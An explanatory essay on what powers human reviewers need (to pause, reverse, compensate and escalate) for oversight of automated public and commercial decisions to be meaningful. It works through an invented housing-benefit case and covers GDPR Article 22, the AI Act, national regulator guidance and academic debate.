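# What powers a human reviewer needs for oversight of automated decisions to be real

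## What it means to review an automated decision

Public agencies and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from the tax inspector. Some systems apply fixed rules written by a programmer. Others use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases. Both kinds produce an *automated output* about a person, such as a score, a flag, a recommendation or a finished decision. Because these outputs can be wrong, laws and internal policies often require a person to examine them. A *reviewer* is a person who examines an automated output about an individual, before or after it takes effect. *Overseer* is a broader term for anyone assigned to watch over an automated system, including people who are responsible for the system as a whole but don't review individual cases.

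The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human in the process is unlikely to stop a system from harming people. Much depends on what the reviewer can do after finding a mistake, as a single case can show.

### One claim, from score to court

In this invented case, Ana rents a flat and receives €600 a month in housing benefit, which depends on her income. Her employer misses the January payday and pays all forty of its staff two months' wages in February. On 3 March the benefits agency's system compares Ana's declared income with payroll records. It treats the double wage as an undeclared pay rise and gives her claim a risk score of 82 out of 100. Every claim that scores above 70 goes on a list for investigation, including hers. Ana does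 not receive the payment due on 15 March.

On 20 April the agency issues its decision, signed by a caseworker. It finds that Ana has under-declared her income since December, ends her benefit and demands back €1,800, the three payments from December to February. Ana objects in May and encloses her payslips. In early July a second official looks at the same payroll total and rejects her objection. A court hears her appeal at the start of November. By then she has gone without eight payments, €4,800 in all. Borrowing to cover the rent has cost her €310 in interest and late fees.

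Automated decisions don't require advanced technology. A two-line rule could produce Ana's flag, and the EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making, alongside those that use AI.

### Where a person can enter

A person can intervene in this process before an output takes effect, afterwards if the claimant asks, or by supervising the whole system. These roles are usually called human "in the loop", "out of the loop" and "on the loop", respectively. The European Commission drew similar distinctions in a 2020 White Paper on AI, which *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) discusses alongside existing data protection law. In the Commission's example of intervention beforehand, only a human may reject an application for social security. In its example of intervention afterwards, a machine may reject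 a credit card application as long as a person can review the rejection later. Its example of supervision is a stop button in a driverless car.

The caseworker who signs on 20 April acts before the formal decision in Ana's case, but five weeks after the money stopped. If the score alone stopped the payment, the harm began before anyone had reviewed her case. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the Commission's White Paper divides "before" from "after" at the moment the output becomes effective, whereas EU data protection law divides them at the moment the output has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Under either test, the relevant date is probably 15 March, when the money stopped. The EDPS similarly regards oversight of a live system as the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

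The official in July and the judge in November review the decision after it is made, and only if Ana challenges it. To do so, she has to understand the letter, find her payslips and meet the deadline. The legal and computing scholar Reuben Binns, whose argument Lazcoz and de Hert take up, sees two problems with relying on such challenges. People with money and education can bring them more easily. Also, only people whom the system wrongly refused have a reason to complain, so reviewers never hear from those to whom it wrongly granted a benefit. A reviewer who works only on request therefore sees an unrepresentative sample of the system's errors.

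Someone who oversees the system, such as the head of the investigations unit or an internal auditor, may never see Ana's payslips. But unlike Ana, that person can see a jump in flags in early March, much of it among people whose employers had paid late.

### Four powers

The *power to pause* is the ability to stop a decision from taking effect, or to stop the system, while someone examines a doubt. A reviewer with this power who noticed two wages in one month could have kept Ana's €600 payment going in March and telephoned her employer. A pause doesn't determine who is right. If Ana had really hidden a pay rise, the agency would have paid out a further €600 or so and then had to recover it. Pausing here means holding back the adverse step until somebody has checked it, so the agency's suspension of the payment on 15 March doesn't count.

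The *power to reverse* is the ability to replace an automated outcome with one that binds the organisation. With it, the official in July could have restored the benefit, cancelled the €1,800 demand and released the four payments then missing. An official who can only recommend a change, or only send the claim back to a system that will score it 82 again, does not have this power. The court presumably does. But even a complete reversal in November, which pays the €4,800 and cancels the debt, leaves Ana €310 worse off than if the system had never flagged her.

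The *power to compensate* fills that gap. It is the ability to repair the loss a wrong decision has caused, beyond correcting the decision. In Ana's case it would cover the interest and late fees, and possibly the eight months of worry, if the applicable law recognises such a loss. If her landlord had evicted her in September, correcting the decision would not give her back the flat, and money would be the only remedy left.

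The last is the *power to escalate*, which lets the reviewer send a case or a suspected system fault to someone who must respond and can act on it. A mailbox that nobody has to answer does not qualify. An official could correct Ana's claim but leave the matching rule unchanged, so that it would flag her again the next time her employer pays late. Some of her thirty-nine colleagues may also receive housing benefit, and some of those may not have objected. Escalation would take the fault to someone who can change the rule and search for other claims it has affected. This power may do little for Ana's own arrears, since it mostly helps people the reviewer has never met.

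No single reviewer needs to hold all four powers. A caseworker might pause and escalate a case, an objections officer might reverse the decision, and a separate office might pay compensation. But someone must hold each power, and Ana's case must reach that person in time to make a difference.

### Conditions for using the powers

Holding a power is different from being in a position to use it. Four conditions recur in the discussion: time, information, competence and independence.

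How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement. In the EDPS's example, checking whether a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Ana's case needs more time because the payroll total is accurate and the mistake lies in what the agency inferred from it. Her reviewer needs information, which here means the two wage payments and their dates as well as the figure 82. The reviewer also needs the competence to recognise that a payroll record may show when an employer paid and not which month the pay was for. The EDPS describes a shortage of competence in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers used a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, reportedly often without enough training to interpret the scores. A reviewer is independent if nobody punishes or quietly discourages them for departing from the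 output.

A reviewer can have the necessary powers without the conditions to use them, or the reverse, and the remedies differ. A caseworker who has the full file and enough time but cannot change the outcome needs a new rule or a new software function, while one who can change the outcome but has only ninety seconds per claim needs fewer claims.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal provision on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It is based on a 1995 provision that, according to Lazcoz and de Hert, authorities rarely enforced and organisations easily got around.

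Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The wording suggests that a person must invoke this right. However, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection regulators until 2018, read it as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. Most legal scholars agree with that reading.

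The second paragraph lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on a law instead, and this guaranteed minimum does not extend to decisions that a law authorises. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that the GDPR leaves open which safeguards count as suitable for those decisions, so Ana's right to human intervention depends on what her national parliament wrote. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a public summary from Ireland's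 Data Protection Commission, blurs the difference by saying that the safeguards "may include" human intervention whichever exception applies. That wording is about right for Ana but too weak for someone whose bank relies on a contract.

If a human is involved before a decision has its effect, the decision falls outside Article 22's ban because it no longer rests solely on automated processing. Human involvement afterwards is a safeguard for people subject to the solely automated decisions that the article permits, and it mainly serves their right to contest the result.

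The first job gives organisations a strong reason to want their review to count as real. Suppose the caseworker's signature of 20 April qualifies. The agency then needs none of the three exceptions and owes Ana none of the safeguards attached to them. Nor does it have the GDPR's special duties to inform people about solely automated decisions, although the regulation's general rules still apply. If the signature does not qualify, the agency must point to a law that authorises the automated decision and suitably protects her, and without one it has acted unlawfully. The fines can be large, while a signature takes a caseworker only a few minutes. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber with Article 22.

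Critics concluded some time ago that organisations would respond with *nominal review*, which takes place on paper but cannot change the outcome or does not examine it. Lazcoz and de Hert trace this criticism to Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who relied on a German judgment under the 1995 rules. Lazcoz and de Hert doubt that the judgment still carries much weight, and they cite the Working Party's position that an organisation cannot escape the ban by fabricating human involvement. Even so, an agency can avoid the Article 22 ban by having a review that counts as human involvement, whether or not the reviewer ever catches a mistake.

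Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a critique by the digital rights network EDRi, describes the proposed change to Article 22 as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, an organisation could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. In a working draft, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, returned to the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026. White (2026) explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training,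 weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should reach one in February. The existing article applies until the institutions agree.

### Automation bias, and authority on paper

Human review can become empty even when an agency doesn't intend it to. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for contrary evidence. The official who handles Ana's objection in July starts with a score of 82 and a payroll total that seems to support it, so her payslips look like a discrepancy to explain away. Aviation research that the EDPS cites found this tendency was stronger under time pressure. The EDPS argues that when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs the decision.

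Frequent agreement with a tool is weak evidence of this bias, however. The EDPS gives the police in Durham, England, as a classic case. From 2017, they used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and they frequently followed its recommendation. But if the tool was often right, officers who thought hard about every suspect would also have followed it often. To distinguish bias from careful judgment, one has to know what officers did when the tool was wrong.

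The other cause lies in the organisation. *Formal authority* is what the rules let a reviewer do, and *effective authority* is what the reviewer can do in practice without obstruction or penalty. Some overseers lack even formal authority. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Others have formal authority but little effective authority. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but according to the EDPS, the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

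Fear can stop a reviewer from changing an output, just as a manager's order can. The EDPS notes that reviewers may leave an output alone because they worry about what will happen if they override it and it later proves correct. The official in July has reason to worry. If the official restores Ana's benefit and she did hide a pay rise, the file will show who let her off, whereas an official who confirms a wrong score will appear to have followed the system.

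## What theory says an overseer must be able to do

The official who handles Ana's objection in July needs more than the authority to change the decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person oversees a system effectively only under four conditions. Someone can reliably prevent a harm if an action that would prevent it is open to them, they know about both the danger and the action, they can carry it out, and they want to.

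### Four conditions

Four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for real oversight. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

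Suppose Ana's official lacks only causal power. The official compares the payslips with the payroll record, sees that February's figure contains two months' wages and enters a correction, but the agency's software ignores corrections to any claim that scores above 70, so Ana gets no money. Sterz and colleagues call an option that has no effect a pseudo-option. Their own examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a setting where nobody takes account of what the overseer does.

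An official without epistemic access could restore the benefit but sees only the score and the payroll total, and so has no reason to. The official needs to know that a late payday can look like a pay rise, and whether restoring the benefit also cancels the €1,800 demand. They do not need technical knowledge of how the system arrived at 82, because Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk.

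An overseer needs enough self-control to stay attentive. One of Sterz and colleagues' examples is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Something similar can happen in an office. If Ana's file is the ninetieth of the day, an official who has the payslips and wants to help may still overlook them.

An official who lacks only fitting intentions understands a system's mistake and could correct it, but would rather meet a savings target. Sterz and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which a racist oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. Power and knowledge allow this overseer to do more damage. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could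 make suitable intentions more likely.

Time, information and competence, which Ana's reviewers also need, mostly contribute to epistemic access. Independence is harder to classify. Suppose the official may reverse decisions but must write a report on each reversal, and a manager counts the reports against them. Reversing is then unattractive but possible, and Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from pseudo-options. They treat this mainly as a problem of intentions, since someone who must report an override and expects to have no good explanation for it may leave a bad output alone. That seems wrong, because the official may badly want to help Ana, and the obstacle is the manager's penalty for doing so.

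Sterz and colleagues hold that three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An official whose corrections the software discards is therefore not morally responsible for Ana's lost payments, even if their name is on the letter. People in that position may see it the same way. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their definition as a legal one.

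### Capability and feasibility

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and deals better with the official whose manager counts reversals. It distinguishes *oversight capability*, which concerns the person, from *intervention feasibility*, which concerns the action. Capability covers the overseer's authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility depends on how often someone has to intervene, how much effort and money that takes, what reputational harm it causes, what happens if the intervention is a mistake, and which policies apply.

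Intervention may not be feasible even for a capable reviewer. If reversing a decision requires a form that takes forty minutes to fill in, twelve reversals take up an eight-hour day. An agency that sees few reversals might send its officials for training without realizing that the form is the problem.

Gaube and colleagues similarly divide monitoring into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. The dates of Ana's wage payments might be missing from the official's screen, they might be in a column nobody reads, or the official might read them and mistakenly conclude that her pay has gone up. The agency would need to change its software in the first case, its screen layout in the second and its training in the third.

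The framework is a way of finding gaps, and Gaube and colleagues have tried it only as a documentation exercise, in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could fall between two designated overseers. They leave it to future research to determine whether organisations that close such gaps make fewer harmful decisions.

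### Gates and switches

An overseer's abilities are of little use at the wrong point in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the loose terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" with a causal distinction. A person is a *gate* if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and a *switch* if it produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them. The human is a gate when a computer acts only once they approve, and a switch when it gives them a limited time to object. An older scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux think they differ in kind. If the human falls asleep, the computer waiting for approval does nothing, while the one waiting for an objection goes ahead.

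Ana's caseworker was a gate on 20 April, because the agency could not issue its formal decision without a signature. But the payment had already stopped by default on 15 March, and no gate applied to that step. Anyone who could have prevented it was a switch. The agency can therefore say truthfully that a human approves every decision, even though payments stop without anyone's approval.

Baum and Laux argue that only a "switch", a person who can intervene in the process, exercises oversight in the proper sense. A "gate", who must click "approve" before anything happens, is part of the process and may lack the distance to judge it. They read Article 22 of the GDPR as naturally calling for a gate, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, as calling for a switch with real capacity to intervene. In their view, a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a gate who approves everything.

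That comparison is between a good switch and a bad gate. When a decision would hurt someone, a gate protects them if the reviewer fails to act, an advantage Baum and Laux don't discuss. If the agency needed approval to stop Ana's payment and the approver was off sick, she would keep her €600, whereas she would lose it if the agency relied on someone to object. An agency could use both, and Baum and Laux accept that one person sometimes has to fill both roles. In that case, they would add an independent overseer at another level and design the system to show when the reviewer disagrees with independent benchmarks.

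### Reversing without pausing

Baum and Laux judge timing by whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, however long that takes. An agency that held its decisions for a week and released them only after a review would meet this test, but one that stopped payments at once and reviewed those decisions the next morning would not.

Reversing a decision after it has caused harm helps only as far as the harm can be undone. Like Binns, Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that many people can't use a remedy they have to request, and adds that a slow remedy gives the harm time to take hold. Reversal alone therefore works tolerably well for people with savings but badly for those who live from one payment to the next, who are the people a housing benefit is for.

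*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes two roles in which a person is there to stop or slow an automated system. In a resilience role, the person takes over or shuts the system down when it fails. In a friction role, the person protects against harm by slowing the system down, as a reviewer would if regulators required human approval of individual high-frequency trades.

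Pausing a decision during review costs money, though. Suppose the agency flags 100 claims of €600 in a month, 20 of them wrongly, and takes a month to check them. If it stops payment first, 20 households go without €12,000 they are entitled to. If it keeps paying, €48,000 goes to 80 households that are not entitled to it. In cash alone, stopping first looks better as long as fewer than half the flags are wrong. The argument for pausing therefore has to rest on how easily each loss can be undone. The agency can recover some of the overpayments by deducting them from later benefits, but a family that loses its home over a missed payment can't easily get it back.

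In other settings, the pause itself may cause harm. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that flags bleeding in brain scans, where waiting for someone to check each alert could delay urgent treatment. A sensible rule would avoid by default whichever step is harder to undo, which is usually stopping a benefit or waiting to act on a brain scan.

### Who should compensate

Theorists of oversight say less about compensation. Gaube and colleagues' examples of intervention are correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system, but not paying for the damage. Yet they measure oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a quick payment might count. If the agency covered Ana's late fees in July, she might keep her tenancy, whereas the same sum two years later would only compensate her for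 harm already done.

There are good reasons to give the job to a separate body. A reviewer whose own department pays for mistakes has an incentive to overlook them. Sterz and colleagues describe a comparable conflict in hiring, where a manager has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them. Valuing a loss also takes different evidence. Payslips are enough to restore Ana's benefit, but her €310 claim depends on loan statements. A separate body could also examine the role of whoever wrote the matching rule, as well as that of the official who signed the letter.

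But if a separate body handled compensation, Ana would have to find it, submit a second application and wait, all for €310. Green's objection to remedies that people must request applies here too. One solution would be to let the reviewer who reverses a decision repay documented costs from a central budget, up to a fixed limit, and pass larger or disputed losses to the separate body without making the claimant start again. Oversight would then include the power to start compensation, but not always to set the amount.

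### Escalating instead of deciding

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* overseers deal with single outputs before they cause harm. *Systemic* overseers look at patterns across outputs and can have the system retrained or redesigned. *Compliance* overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who finds a risk they can't deal with can flag it to another layer. In the hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to its vendor.

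Escalation can make up for a reviewer's missing authority in a single case if someone else has that authority and must use it in time. Suppose the official in July can't restore Ana's benefit but can send her claim to a colleague who can. The colleague must answer within five days, and the payments resume in the meantime. Ana is then about as well off as if the official had decided the case alone. If the payments didn't resume, she would have to wait without them, and if the colleague had no duty to answer, escalation would be another pseudo-option. Escalation depends on pausing the decision even more than reversal does, because a second person adds further delay.

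If the matching rule is faulty, escalation is the better power, since few agencies would want individual officials rewriting the rule. An independent person at the systemic layer may also see problems that front-line officials have stopped noticing. But, as in the hiring exercise, each overseer could leave the problem to the other. A named recipient and a deadline would help. An official with neither would be much like the motor vehicle office clerk whom Crootof and colleagues describe, who can only tell people that the computer won't allow anything else.

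### Reasons to limit a reviewer's powers

The power to correct wrong outputs also lets a reviewer replace correct ones with mistakes. Crootof and colleagues cite a finding that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. Algorithms have many faults, but they usually produce the same result from the same inputs, and people in identical circumstances have a reasonable claim to identical treatment.

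Bias is a more serious worry. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Human reviewers are also slow and expensive, so each extra review makes everyone else wait longer.

A reviewer can also be captured, and come to serve someone other than the public. Crootof and colleagues raise the cynical possibility that an organisation keeps a person in the process because powerful interests can influence that person. They also note that professionals who want to protect their jobs may say they are worried about errors. An employee who has absorbed the organisation's way of thinking is also unlikely to make a decision that the organisation dislikes.

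These are reasons to design the powers carefully, but they apply more strongly to some of the four than to others. A mistaken pause is temporary and a mistaken escalation mostly wastes a colleague's time, so an agency could give both powers to many people. Reversal needs more control. Green says that two controls already in use, written reasons and a supervisor's approval, are worth evaluating. But Sterz and colleagues' warning about reports suggests that these controls would discourage good reversals as well as bad ones. An agency could instead require a supervisor's approval only when a reviewer wants to make the outcome worse for the person concerned. That rule would have applied to the judges who overrode recommendations to release. It would not stop a reviewer from reserving leniency for people of one race, a pattern somebody could detect only by comparing many decisions.

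### The case against relying on reviewers

Green doubts that better-designed powers would solve the problem. Of the 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms that Green surveyed, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green reads most research as suggesting that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. If so, the policies fail to help, and they also do harm because a reviewer's presence reassures the public and lawmakers about systems they might otherwise reject.

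Having a human overseer also gives the people in charge someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed how people had used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

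Green finds a basic contradiction in many of these policies. An agency adopts an algorithm because it expects better predictions than its staff can make, then relies on the same staff to spot the bad ones. If the agency expects staff to override the algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Even if reviewers caught every error, an accurate system could still expand surveillance or deepen inequality, and reliable quality control would make it harder to oppose.

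Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the more a decision depends on individual judgement, or the less trustworthy the algorithm, the weaker the case for using it. If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency would need evidence that they can do the job, ideally from experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and it would keep monitoring them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

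Crootof and colleagues criticize the reflex of adding a person to an automated system, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. Lawmakers assume that combining people, who handle context well, with machines, which handle repetition well, will produce a system with both strengths. The combination may instead have both weaknesses, along with new ones that come from handing work back and forth. In sixteen known crashes, for example, Tesla's driving software gave up control less than a second before impact, so the drivers had full authority over the car but no time to use it.

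Crootof and colleagues propose deciding what the person is for, then regulating the whole system around that role. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to explain a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but not necessarily the power to alter it. Someone who is there to absorb the blame only has to be present. They cite US rail safety rules as a better model, because these require designers of automatic braking systems to give operators adequate warning before they have to act and tell them what the system has done and why.

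### What defenders reply

Sterz and colleagues say the evidence on human oversight is mixed. Operators have caught system errors in some studies, and researchers are learning what helps them do it. They also argue that nobody can sensibly accept or reject oversight without first saying what would make it effective. Green's survey gives this argument some support, since none of the policies that required meaningful involvement defined it.

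Part of the dispute is over the definition of "human oversight". Green uses the term to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues include people who monitor patterns, redesign systems and enforce the law, so their definition covers some of what Green calls institutional oversight. Green's proposal still adds public consent and a burden of proof that applies before the system goes live.

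Green's burden of proof addresses a gap in the defenders' account. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer must be effective enough for the context but don't say how much is enough, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that nobody has a settled standard for "safe enough". An agency could therefore declare all four conditions met and change nothing. Green's rules would require it to test them. A trial in which officials reviewed a few claims with late paydays might have exposed Ana's problem before the system flagged anyone. But no trial would catch everything, so people would still need somebody who could correct the mistakes it missed, and Green doesn't propose removing reviewers altogether.

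The defenders only partly answer the objection about blame. Sterz and colleagues' definition implies that a reviewer without real power doesn't deserve blame, but an agency could still discipline that reviewer. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge the danger of scapegoating and call for clear roles and ways to evaluate whether oversight works.

The four conditions do less to address Green's point about perfect reviewers. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as reducing the risks of a system that somebody has already decided to use. The official in July could meet all four conditions and restore Ana's benefit within a day, but still have no say in whether the agency should score tenants at all. The agency's leaders make that choice, and Green would have them defend it in public before the system scores its first claim.

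## Which powers the law requires

Laws on automated decisions commonly require that someone be able to change a wrong outcome. They seldom require the organisation to delay a decision's harmful effects until that person has reviewed the case, and they rarely require anyone to respond to a reviewer who finds a faulty rule. The laws also apply to different organisations. The GDPR covers Ana's benefits agency whatever software it uses, while the AI Act covers the agency only if the software counts as AI. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app. California's rules apply to businesses but not to public agencies.

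### Reversing a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR does not define human involvement, so regulators take their definition from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party last revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, a review counts only if it is more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. Someone who reviews a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding meets this test, but someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not.

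Ana's caseworker could fail the test in April in two ways. The caseworker has no authority if the agency's software will issue only the letter it has already drafted. Or the caseworker may have had the authority to refuse to sign, but read only the score and not the relevant data.

The test only determines whether a decision falls outside Article 22, so an agency doesn't need such a reviewer if a law properly authorises it to make solely automated decisions. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) considers the same criteria relevant when someone has a right to human intervention after a decision. It also points out that software can reduce a reviewer's authority without removing it, for example by offering only "yes" or "no" where an official could once have tailored a solution.

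California has put a similar test into binding regulations. The state's rules on automated decision-making technology don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, from 1 January 2027, consumers can generally opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

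The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is vaguer about the reviewer. It replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, in force since February 2026, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, but the Act doesn't mention authority or competence. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, uses the EU guidelines' wording about authority and competence in its guidance for law enforcement, *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*. It put its general guidance, *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, under review because of the Act.

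The British reform lets organisations automate decisions in more cases than the GDPR does, keeping the strict limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. But its safeguards apply whatever legal basis the organisation relies on. A claimant in Ana's position in Britain could therefore obtain human intervention and contest a solely automated decision under the Act itself, without relying on another law.

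The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The supplier's duty matters because a manager's instructions can't give an official a power that the software lacks.

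Ana's case may fall outside the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A comparison of declared income with payroll records could be such a rule. If a model learned from past cases how to produce the score of 82, the Act would probably apply. Ana would then have a right to an explanation and could complain to a regulator, but she would have no right under the Act to make the overseer reverse the decision.

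These duties also do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new deadlines have been in force since July. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

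The Platform Work Directive requires that the people overseeing automated decisions have the authority to override them. A worker can also ask the platform to review a decision and expect a written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it, also within two weeks. If an app wrongly docks a courier a day's pay, the correction therefore isn't left to a reviewer's discretion. The duty to rectify doesn't cover decisions that are mistaken but infringe nobody's rights.

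### Workload and penalties

The 2018 guidelines don't cover how much time a reviewer needs or what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens addressed both subjects in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft it issued in March 2025. In one of the draft's examples, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained to the manager how to change the record.

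The draft sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It warns against daily targets and says that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the review. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, gives an example of an absurd workload, in which a reviewer who has to check a hundred 100-page reports a day must read about 21 pages a minute.

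The AEPD also looks for less obvious pressure, such as a cap on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims and instructs its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. Such reviewers could have full authority over each claim and still not be free to use it across all the claims they review.

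The Dutch draft says a reviewer should not be punished for making a mistake when going against the algorithm. It also says that incorrect decisions may still have consequences and that the organisation must be able to check the quality of reviews. These positions are compatible if the organisation responds to honest mistakes with feedback and training. It would also have to treat a wrong acceptance as seriously as a wrong reversal, which the draft doesn't spell out. Otherwise the official who handles Ana's objection still has a reason to confirm the score. The draft recommends some monitoring, including a count of how often reviewers reject an algorithm's output, but recognises that monitoring can itself make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm.

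The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), lists manageable workloads and genuine authority to override among the requirements. The document is guidance on the GDPR and creates no new law. Several respondents to the consultation asked about its legal status, according to the regulator's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

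The regulator applied this guidance two weeks later in a letter to the Dutch tax authority. In the letter's annexes, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), it says a reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders this, the law may treat the decision as solely automated. On that reading, an agency could break the law through understaffing alone, because Article 22 would still apply if a caseworker had full authority but only ninety seconds per claim.

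The tax authority had more than a hundred tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for attention. It reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and didn't know about a few. The regulator told the authority to find out whether the reported intervention was meaningful, but accepted that a tool may not need a reviewer if its output has no significant effect on anyone. Fewer than one in ten of the tools had gone through a data protection impact assessment. Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation should use this assessment to record what its human reviewers do and at what stage.

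Few binding rules protect the reviewer. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The AI Act requires "support" for overseers and extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Whistleblower protection would help an official who reported an unlawful system, but probably not one whose manager thinks they reverse too many decisions. The British and Californian provisions on automated decisions contain no equivalent protection.

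### Pausing a decision or a system

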